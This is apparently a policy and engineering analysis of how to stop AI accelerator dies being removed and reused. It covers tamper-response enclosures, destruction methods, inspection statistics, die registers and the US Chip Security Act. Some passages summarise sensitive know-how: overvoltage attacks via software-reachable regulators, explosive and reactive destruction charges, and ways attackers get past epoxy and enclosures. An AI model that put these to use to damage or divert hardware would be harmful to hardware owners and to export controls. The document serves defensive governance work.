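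*PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) provides better evidence from an attack on ordinary servers. It showed that raising the supply voltage beyond its specified range can permanently damage Intel Xeon processors and leave the server inoperable. The processors were unmodified, and the voltage came from the regulators already on the board.

The capacitors have to be large enough, because a board has many small capacitors of its own that steady the die's supply. If a capacitor C₁ at voltage V₁ discharges into a supply line with capacitance C₂ at voltage V₂, they settle at

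V = (C₁V₁ + C₂V₂) / (C₁ + C₂)

Suppose the supply line has 10,000 microfarads of capacitance at 0.8 volts. A 1,000-microfarad capacitor charged to 48 volts would raise the line to about 5.1 volts, more than six times the normal level. A 100-microfarad capacitor would raise it to only about 1.3 volts. The real voltages would be lower, because the die draws current while the voltage rises.

A test should also measure how much computing power survives. Chipmakers routinely sell chips with a few faulty units turned off. An overvoltage that destroyed only a third of an AI chip's computing units would make the chip unsellable, but an adversary might still be able to use it.

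Antifuses would do more thorough damage. Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding thousands or millions of them in a chip that works only while they are in a particular state. The tamper response would change enough of them to disable the chip permanently. But a designer who can add antifuses can also add a licence check like Petrie's, which keeps the chip off by default and needs no alarm. The licence check would therefore usually be the better choice, with antifuses as an extra layer.

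*Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* presents a printed reactive layer that fits onto an ordinary chip and destroyed one with heat in less than 10 milliseconds. The result depended heavily on the amount of material. The test chip had a volume of about 120 cubic millimetres, while an H100's die probably has around 600, so the result might not hold for a large accelerator.

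*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, argued for small commercial explosive charges instead, because industry already makes them to a reliable standard. Of eight tests on Nvidia's P100, an old data-centre accelerator, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The talk concluded that the method is effective when the charge is in the right place. For an unsecured die, knocking the chip loose could be worse than doing nothing, because the adversary might no longer need to desolder it.

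Fracture is slower. In KAUST's *Self-destructible electronics is a Mission Impossible no more* (2017), a polymer swelled to about seven times its volume when heated above 80°C and cracked a thin silicon chip. AI chips can run at about that temperature, so an accelerator would need a polymer with a higher threshold. KAUST's team found that they could adjust the threshold. *Stretchable and Biodegradable Thermally Expandable Composites with Microfluidics* describes a more recent composite that expands about 60-fold and burst an array of transistors, but the array was part of a soft, stretchable device. An accelerator die is thicker, and its package and cooling plate hold it firmly, so cracking it would take much more force.

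*Towards Transient Electronics through Heat Triggered Shattering of Off-the-Shelf Electronic Chips* describes a way to shatter ordinary chips. The same researchers had previously destroyed the surface features of test chips with corrosive agents and with a reactive film. According to the paper, many earlier self-destructing devices needed special materials and took between several minutes and a few days to work. Another drawback of corrosion is that a corrosive liquid must stay sealed beside expensive electronics for years.

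Much of this research aims to protect information. *Research on Insurance Method for Energetic Materials on Information Self-Destruction Chips* mentions a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2013, and a German programme with more than €25 million in funding. *Research on Energetic Micro-Self-Destruction Devices with Fast Responses* favours physical destruction because attackers keep getting better at breaking encryption. These projects count a test as successful if nobody can read the chip afterwards, but a regulator would need to know whether the chip can still multiply matrices.

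### Photonic dies and analog arrays

Overvoltage would probably disable an analog in-memory chip if the pulse reached the right circuits. In the closest test, from *Tamper-sensitive pre-formed ReRAM-based PUFs* (2022), a fixed 1.9 volts destroyed an entire array of resistive memory cells. Those cells generated keys and did not hold a neural network's weights. In an accelerator, converters and access transistors stand between the supply and the cells, and they might fail first and shield the array. The chip would still be disabled, because the array can't compute without them. IBM's 64-core chip uses phase-change cells, a different technology that would need its own test.

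The effect on a photonic die is harder to judge because the destruction tests described above all used electronic devices. Overvoltage could burn out the die's heaters and damage its modulators and photodiodes, but it would leave the waveguides, the channels that carry the light, largely intact.

Burning out the heaters might be enough to disable a mesh that needs them to correct large manufacturing errors, as AIST's optical switch does. Its new owner couldn't recalibrate it without them. The tamper response would have to burn out most of the heaters, though, and a design with smaller errors would depend on them less.

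Overvoltage can't damage a die that only guides and mixes light, since the die has no electrical parts. Fracturing it is more promising, because a crack through the waveguides would interrupt the light regardless of the state of the electronics. A regulator would need a separate destruction test for each photonic design, measuring optical accuracy before and after.

### Sensing, stored energy and speed

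The usual sensor is a conductive mesh or a winding conductor in the enclosure wall. Cutting or moving it changes its resistance or capacitance. A radio sensor can instead transmit inside the enclosure and measure how the waves reflect. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one prototype used only metallic probes, so a plastic or ceramic tool might be harder to detect. They would add sensors for light, radiation, voltage and temperature.

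Sensors have improved because attackers kept getting past the old ones. Anderson describes how manufacturers moved from lid switches to light sensors, then to solid epoxy with fine wires embedded in it. In 2018 a researcher exposed a battery-powered chip protected by such wires while it was running. IBM's 4758, a leading security module of the early 2000s, used four overlapping conductive patterns in a plastic sheet. The sheet was enclosed in a chemically similar material, which made the conductors hard to find.

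The sensors and the response both need power even when the accelerator has none. Petrie and Aarne propose a battery, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the power on even during shipment. If the sensors drew 50 microamps, for example, a 2,000 milliamp-hour battery would last about four and a half years. The designer must also decide what happens as the battery runs down. If the device destroys the die before the battery runs out, an owner who forgets to change the battery loses an accelerator. If it does nothing, an adversary can wait until the battery is dead and then open the enclosure.

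A PUF enclosure can protect data without a battery because opening it makes the decryption key unrecoverable. It can't disable the die this way, because losing the key doesn't damage the die.

The response also has to be fast enough:

t(detect) + t(trigger) + t(destroy) < t(bypass)

Here t(bypass) is the time between the first detectable disturbance and the moment the intruder disconnects the response from the die. Petrie and Aarne expect active sensors to take on the order of milliseconds to react. A reactive layer that takes another 10 milliseconds could disable the die before a person with a drill disconnected it, and perhaps before some faster tools did. A polymer that takes 10 seconds would give an intruder who had practised on other enclosures much more time to disconnect it.

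### Getting 1,200 watts out

Bank security modules never had to get rid of anything like the B200's 1,200 watts.

If the tamper-sensing layer goes between the chip and its cooling plate, all the heat must pass through it. The temperature difference across the layer is

ΔT = P × d / (k × A)

where P is the heat, d the layer's thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A the chip's area. The B200's two dies cover about 1,600 square millimetres. A layer 0.1 millimetres thick with a conductivity of 1 watt per metre per degree, plausible for a polymer with a conductive filler, would add 75°C. Most accelerators couldn't tolerate that. A material ten times as conductive would add 7.5°C, which might be acceptable. The same calculation applies to a reactive or expanding layer on the face of the die, so those methods may have to act from the edges or from underneath.

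The enclosure could instead include the cooling plate. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path inside, and radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe would cross the boundary.

### What certified modules show

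FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, and level 4 is its highest grade of physical protection. IBM's 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4. Anderson and his students tried to break the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware. But they found flaws in the commands its banking software accepted, which let a programmer extract PINs or keys without opening the case. A guarantee processor could have similar flaws, so a strong enclosure wouldn't be enough.

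FIPS 140 Level 3 is much weaker than Level 4, and Anderson says experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. A regulator who wants tamper response should therefore be wary of a claim of "FIPS 140 certification" that doesn't give the level.

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, though somebody had broken an older IBM module. One of the four is apparently a whole server, so protection at this level isn't limited to small cards. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the server as the first cloud-ready one with this certification. TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware, according to a job notice posted by Jonathan H.

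These products show that companies can make and sell very good enclosures. They are weaker evidence that an enclosure can protect an unsecured die, because level 4 modules are mainly designed to erase secrets. Petrie and Aarne also found little public information on how current devices resist tampering, so it is hard to judge whether the same methods would work in an enclosure that holds a hot accelerator.

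They concede that state attackers can likely defeat the best current enclosures, which is a bigger problem for a binding than for a seal. A state that has openly left a treaty can practise on accelerators that have already failed, then use the best method on working ones. Still, with a destructive response, the state loses a die each time it fails, whereas withholding firmware would leave that die intact for later use.

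Suppose a state with 100,000 accelerators gets past the response one time in ten, and 80% of the dies it recovers survive the move to a new board. It ends up with 8,000 working dies, at about $5,600 each using the cost model's invented figures. If practice raises its success rate to nine in ten, it gets 72,000. The enclosure's value therefore depends on whether opening one teaches the state how to open the next. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips and having several protections check and trigger one another, so that an attacker can't study each protection separately.

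### False alarms, repair and transport

Even if false alarms are rare for any one enclosure, a large data centre will have them regularly. With N enclosures and an annual false-alarm rate r for each, the expected number of false alarms is N × r a year. If r is 0.1%, or one false alarm per enclosure every thousand years, an owner with 100,000 accelerators should expect about 100 false alarms a year if each accelerator has its own enclosure.

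| Accelerators per enclosure | Enclosures | False alarms a year | Accelerators destroyed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 12,500 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 72 | about 1,390 | about 1.4 | 100 |

At an assumed $40,000 per accelerator, the hardware loss is $4 million a year, or 0.1% of the fleet's value. Most owners could probably afford that, but the interruptions may matter more. With one accelerator per enclosure, false alarms would interrupt a 90-day training run on the whole fleet about 25 times. If the annual false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, they would interrupt it about every nine hours. Larger enclosures interrupt the work less often, but each alarm destroys more hardware, and a bigger wall with more sensors would probably produce false alarms at a higher rate.

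Adding sensors raises the false alarm rate if any of them can trigger the response alone, as Petrie and Aarne suggest to avoid a single point of failure. With 20 independent sensors, each must have about one-twentieth the false alarm rate of a single sensor to keep the overall rate the same. Requiring two sensors to agree would cut false alarms sharply, but an intruder might then need to avoid only some of the sensors. A compromise would be to cut the power and erase secrets at the first warning and destroy the die only on stronger evidence, though an intruder could use the delay.

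The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. A cooling failure or an earthquake could set off thousands of enclosures at once, and a saboteur with access to the building might do so deliberately. For a large owner, this is probably a more serious risk than the steady loss of a hundred accelerators a year.

Repair is difficult for similar reasons. Security modules now keep replaceable parts such as batteries outside the protected core, but an accelerator has many more components that can fail. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators in each enclosure so that the system can keep running after a few failures. Working around failures is easier when the accelerators connect through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where one failed chip complicates the routing.

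A procedure for turning off the tamper response would make repairs possible, but an adversary could steal or forge the authorisation. Requiring two people to authorise it may not help much in practice. Anderson found that bank managers who were supposed to enter separate keys themselves often gave both keys to the engineer.

Transport causes trouble even without explosives. A module that responds to freezing can't travel reliably by ordinary air freight, since aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. Some military devices contain thermite charges, measured precisely to destroy a memory chip without releasing gas from its steel can. The BSides Las Vegas talk lists permits, shipping tests, staff training, containment and disposal as work still to do before anyone could use its method in an ordinary data centre.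 Overvoltage avoids most of these problems, which is another reason to try it first.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

A device that can destroy an accelerator looks a lot like a kill switch, which became a sensitive subject in 2025. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips, saying US experts had revealed that the chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this, then set out its case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* attributes to Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr.

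Reber argues that a built-in kill switch is "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and a single point of failure that hostile actors could exploit. He compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US scheme for encryption with government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. He accepts optional software features that the user controls, but objects to controls that can disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent.

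Petrie and colleagues had already partly answered this in April 2025. In their design, tamper detection and response are self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger them remotely. The owner would also know about them, because the design would be open to inspection.

This is a good answer to the fear of remote destruction if the separation is real. *PMFault* shows how easily that separation could fail. Chen and Oswald's attack needed privileged software on the server, but no physical access or password for the management controller, because the voltage regulators were on a bus that software could reach. An overvoltage circuit should therefore have its own capacitors, sensors and wiring, with no data connection to anything else. A retrofit that reused the board's existing regulators to save money would risk creating the weakness Nvidia describes.

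The reply doesn't address the owner's inability to turn the response off, or the risk that a design flaw could destroy working hardware. It also doesn't apply to the guarantee processor's ordinary controls. If the processor stops the accelerator when a firmware update fails to arrive, whoever signs the updates can shut the accelerator down by withholding one, though without damaging it. Governments might accept this if several of them had to agree on each update, but a company buying accelerators from a foreign supplier would have reason to hesitate.

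### Adhesives and packages that break the die

A manufacturer can also make the die likely to break when someone removes it, which requires no sensors or power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest embedding components in materials that are hard to work with, to make an industrial process more expensive for adversaries to set up. A strong adhesive could hold the package to the board so firmly that pulling it off cracks the silicon. Inside the package, the bond between the die and its interposer could be stronger than the die.

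These measures can't cause false alarms and don't need a battery. If the packaging firm applies them, they also protect the die for part of its journey, before it has an enclosure. An adhesive between package and board goes on later, so it doesn't protect packages diverted on the way to the card maker.

Experience with epoxy suggests that patient attackers can get through it. Anderson writes that scraping it away should in theory damage the components underneath, but in practice just takes patience. Precursor, a handheld device for secure applications, comes with epoxy for the owner to apply. According to Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, its designers expect that a well-equipped laboratory could mill away the circuit board from behind and leave the chip in place. An adversary could likewise remove the board from around an accelerator's package instead of pulling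 the package off the board.

Precursor's epoxy is meant to expose tampering and protect secrets, so an attacker who extracts a key succeeds even if the device is destroyed. Someone who wants to reuse a compute die has to keep it working and leave its contacts clean enough to solder again. Adhesives should therefore be more effective at preventing reuse than at protecting keys, though neither O'Gara and colleagues nor Bunnie Studios measures how many chips would survive.

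As in the cost model, the adversary loses computing power as well as money whenever a die breaks on removal. The manufacturer would also lose yield, because it couldn't repair faults that appeared after bonding. Bunnie Studios has the same problem with the Precursor, which it can't repair after the owner has tried to seal it. If 2% of boards failed after bonding and the manufacturer could otherwise have saved their dies, it would lose 2% of its output. A rigid adhesive might also crack good dies in use, because silicon and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they heat up.

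The maker can limit these losses by testing each board thoroughly before bonding and by choosing an adhesive that tolerates normal heating but not the temperatures and forces of removal. Engineers could measure the effects of both fairly cheaply by bonding a few hundred dies, repeatedly heating and cooling some, and having a skilled repair shop try to remove the rest.

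## Counting dies and inspecting enclosures

A defender who can't stop an owner from removing a die may still be able to detect the removal. Seals, inspections and a register of every die need no change to the die, so they suit analog, photonic and startup accelerators with no security of their own. They work fairly well against an owner who takes many dies and has a lot to lose from being caught. They miss any die that never entered an enclosure, and they don't stop an owner who no longer minds being caught.

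### The register, the seals and the messages

The register lists every die from the factory onward, with its current enclosure or location. Each accelerator sits in a sealed, tamper-evident enclosure, and its guarantee processor regularly sends the regulator a signed message that nobody has opened the enclosure. Inspectors visit to check that the register and the messages match the hardware.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a basic version in which inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install security cameras so that declared chips can't be removed unnoticed. This could start immediately, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because distributed training increasingly lets many small sites work as one large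 one, and because chips come from a narrow supply chain that is easier to monitor.

The signed messages cover the time between visits. Each should include the result of the latest check on the die's fingerprint and a fresh random number from the regulator, so that the owner can't replay an old message. If a message doesn't arrive, an inspector visits the site.

Accelerators also stop reporting because they break. As an illustration, if 5% of a fleet of 100,000 failed each year, the regulator would lose contact with about 14 a day. An owner who wanted 500 dies could take them and report ordinary faults, a number equal to a tenth of the year's failures. A failed board may also carry a working die, as the Chinese salvage trade shows. The rules should therefore require the owner to hand over every failed accelerator with its die, and inspectors should confirm that it is the registered die before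 destroying it.

A trusted server can also establish roughly where a message came from by sending a challenge and timing the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 2 milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the method locates only the chip that holds the signing key. For an unsecured die, that chip is the guarantee processor, which could keep replying from the approved building after the die had been removed.

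### How many enclosures to inspect

Suppose an owner has opened a fraction f of the enclosures. A randomly chosen enclosure is intact with probability 1 − f, so n random inspections all find intact ones with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one opened enclosure is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the owner has opened 1% of the enclosures, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that was opened. More generally, if the owner has opened a fraction f of them, a 95% chance takes about 3/f inspections.

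| Share of enclosures opened | Inspections for a 95% chance | Chance with 300 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% |

Three hundred inspections work about as well for a million accelerators as for 20,000, so owners of large fleets need a smaller share of their accelerators inspected. But 1% of a million accelerators is 10,000 dies, and an owner who took only 1,000 of them would probably escape a single round of 300. Later rounds could still catch that owner because the opened enclosures stay opened. With 300 new random inspections every quarter, the chance of catching the owner rises to 70% after a year and 95% after two and a half years.

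For small fleets, the formula overestimates the number of inspections needed, since an inspector doesn't need to check the same enclosure twice. If a company has 200 photonic accelerators and has removed two dies, the inspector needs 155 inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one removal, and might as well check all 200.

The owner also mustn't know which enclosures the inspector will choose, or have time to prepare. An owner with a week's notice could bring in intact accelerators from another site. The inspector should therefore pick serial numbers from the register on arrival, and teams should visit an owner's sites on the same day.

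### Broken seals and dummy dies

The formula assumes that an inspector always recognises an opened enclosure. If the inspector notices only a fraction d of them, the chance becomes

P = 1 − (1 − f×d)ⁿ

With f at 1%, 300 inspections have a 78% chance of detecting at least one opened enclosure if d is one half, but only a 26% chance if d is one tenth. More inspections can make up for an inspector who sometimes misses a scratch or a repaired wire, but not for an owner who has learned to reseal an enclosure perfectly, because d is then zero for every enclosure that owner opens.

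If the seal fails, the inspector has to tell the original die from a dummy. The cheapest dummy is a broken die of the same design, which looks identical and has no other use. It wouldn't pass a test that runs a known workload at full speed, though the owner could say that it had only just failed. A cheaper working die might pass if the test is done carelessly, so the inspector should measure speed and accuracy and compare the die's fingerprint with the one in the register.

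Inspectors could also open some accelerators and examine the dies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers, whose top level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on samples of hardware. The scheme's designers think this level isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Cost may not be the main obstacle for a large owner. At the $40,000 per accelerator assumed earlier, destroying 300 would cost $12 million, or 0.3% of the value of a fleet of 100,000. The company with 200 photonic accelerators couldn't afford to lose 155 of them, so its inspector would need tests that leave the dies working.

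### Dies that never reach an enclosure

Inspectors sample enclosures, so they can't detect that a die was diverted before it was put in one, even if they examine every enclosure. Only the register can reveal this loss, and only if it starts at the foundry and accounts for rejects as well as products.

| Stage | How a die could disappear | What inspectors should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Extra wafers, or working dies reported as rejects | A count of wafers, and the rejects |
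| Packaging house | Working dies reported as broken in assembly | The broken dies |
| Board maker | Packages reported as damaged in soldering or testing | The damaged packages |
| Repair centre | A working die reported as scrap along with its dead board | The die, whether or not it works |

Small errors in reported yield can hide many dies. Suppose a foundry makes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and 62% of the dies work. If it reports 60%, 1,200 working dies never enter the register. Inspectors can prevent this by counting the rejects and watching the foundry destroy them. They should also count dies with a few faulty computing units, since an adversary might still want them.

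The register also needs a way to identify each die. Serial numbers are easy to copy, so the foundry could record a fingerprint of each die when it first tests the wafer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions physical unclonable functions as a possible technique for a chip register, but notes that their security and feasibility need more research.

A register is easier to enforce when there are fewer factories to watch. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips on processes below 14 nanometres as of 2023. FuriosaAI's RNGD, made on a 5-nanometre process, is one of these chips. But that count leaves out factories with older processes, which may be good enough for many analog and photonic dies, and packaging houses, including any that attach optical fibres. A regulator would need to count the facilities for each kind of die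 separately before deciding whether a register was practical.

Making dies on older processes probably doesn't make a single product much harder to monitor, because a startup may well use one foundry and one packaging firm, and inspectors can work at both. A bigger problem is that more countries could make such dies themselves, without the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that export rules now restrict. A state that did so wouldn't need to steal dies from a registered supply. Customs data, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as usable today for spotting suspicious chip flows, wouldn't reveal domestic production, and a few boxes of photonic dies would be hard to pick out among ordinary chip shipments.

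### The comparison with nuclear inspections

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. The hardware should make cheating cost companies and criminal groups more than complying would. If a state attacks the hardware, the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, which is the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to nuclear material.

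The IAEA keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, inspects sites, monitors them remotely, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. A chip register would correspond to the accounts, and monitoring electricity use would correspond to environmental sampling. Like nuclear material, advanced chips require expensive factories, come from a few suppliers and have both civilian and military uses. Chip inspectors would have an easier job in one respect, because they can count separate dies exactly, while inspectors measuring uranium in powder or solution have to allow for measurement error.

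In other respects, chips are harder to detect than nuclear material. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border, but chips give off nothing comparable. Electricity use is also a weak clue because other large computations use just as much, and no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training this way. If analog and photonic chips save as much energy as their makers hope, a secret site full of them would be even harder to notice.

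Part of the case for tamper evidence is that attacks by states don't scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it implausible that even a very capable state would edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That is reasonable for chips with security circuits on the die. But the owner of an unsecured die only has to move it to a new board, and a single Chinese factory reportedly moved about 4,000 GPUs in a month. Inspectors would therefore have to detect removals before the owner could make many, which requires frequent messages and visits.

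The argument was also developed for other hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now and a chip register as achievable in the near term, but it doesn't systematically cover optical, neuromorphic or quantum computing. Inspectors can visit a room of photonic accelerators as easily as a room of GPUs, but someone would have to test whether they could recognise a dummy there.

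The IAEA also works with the consent of the states it inspects, and it took decades to reach its present form. There is no sign of similar consent to chip controls. When US lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

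### What US law would cover

One of those measures is the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips haven't gone to forbidden destinations. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip bills for the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed and that the text could appear within days. The Act was therefore close to passing in early December but wasn't yet law.

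The most detailed recent text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered for the defence bill in June. The final version may differ. The amendment defines the covered products by their export-control numbers, mainly 3A090 and 4A090, and adds "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". The *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025), as introduced, also relied on export-control numbers. A separate amendment that Representative Mast submitted in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) has similar wording about functional equivalents.

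These definitions aren't limited to GPUs. The export-control numbers depend on performance thresholds, so a startup's digital accelerator would count if it were fast enough and sold for data centres. A complete analog or photonic accelerator with similar performance would probably count as functionally equivalent. Whether a bare optical die would count is much less clear, since it can't compute anything without its laser and converters.

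Several exclusions matter here. Huizenga's text leaves out:

- chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which seems to exclude the gaming cards that Chinese workshops rebuild for servers
- central processors that aren't similar to GPUs, which might exclude IBM's Telum, even though it has an AI accelerator on the chip
- chips whose main function is to route network traffic, so a regulator would have to check that a photonic mesh sold as a switch couldn't also multiply matrices
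- any covered product inside the United States

Foundries that don't design the chips are also exempt from the security requirements. The Commerce Department could still ask anyone involved in manufacturing an exported product for information, and it could keep a record of each product's location and current user. This record would be useful, but it is optional and covers exports, so it could miss dies that disappeared at the factory.

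The text accepts several kinds of proof, including periodic on-site audits, statements from a reliable company that it can account for every chip, and timed location signals. An unsecured die could comply through audits, without a root of trust. A company making such statements must also keep secure control of repair and disposal, which would help with the repair-centre problem. Location signals are more contentious. Nvidia's trade association called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

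Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises an earlier version of the Act for requiring only "periodic" audits, because owners would have time to move evidence if audits were not random. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and the June text has the same wording. Rehman also objects that exporters would have a year to comply, up from 180 days in the original bill, and that stronger mechanisms might not follow for about four years.

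Even a strict version of the Act would address only part of the problem. It is meant to detect chips that have gone to the wrong country, not an approved owner moving a die to an unmonitored board in the same building. The Act also does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches or, for location checks, any physical change to the hardware. It does require a later study to estimate the cost of tampering with chips "at-scale", which is the figure a regulator most needs for unsecured dies.

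### What chip smuggling reveals

Smuggling cases give some idea of how much hardware can go missing before anyone acts. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). The servers probably contained mostly Nvidia accelerators. At $40,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy 62,500 accelerators, but the true number must be lower because servers have other expensive parts. These are only charges, but they suggest that ordinary sales records and customs checks can miss tens of thousands of accelerators.

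The case doesn't show how often other kinds of chip go missing. Nvidia's accelerators have many buyers and run widely available software, so a smuggler can sell them easily. A stolen photonic accelerator might have no buyer except a state that already knew how to use it. The lack of well-known cases involving such chips may just reflect how few exist and how little anyone has looked. The alleged smugglers also moved whole servers that never had a secure enclosure, so the case is better evidence for a register than for or against seals.

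### Deterrence and warning time

Inspections deter an owner if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

P × L > G

Here P is the chance of being caught, L is what the owner loses if caught, and G is what the removed dies are worth. Suppose a company with 5,000 accelerators removes 50 dies, worth $330,000 at the earlier substitute price of $6,600 each. If 300 inspections give a 95% chance of detecting the removal, any penalty above about $350,000 makes the company's expected loss larger than its gain. Regulators can easily impose fines that large, and executives who might go to prison have more to lose.

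A state that cheats secretly on a treaty may value the dies much more, but it still risks sanctions and the other side's withdrawal. Once a state has openly left the treaty, L is close to zero, so even certain detection won't deter it.

Detection can still give other states some warning. A factory that moves 4,000 chips a month would take 25 months to move 100,000, and ten such factories would take two and a half months. If every guarantee processor reported daily, other governments would know within a day or so that a state had begun moving chips. That state could finish sooner by making the boards in advance and automating the work, but inspectors and intelligence services could look for an order for 100,000 boards that fit a governed accelerator.
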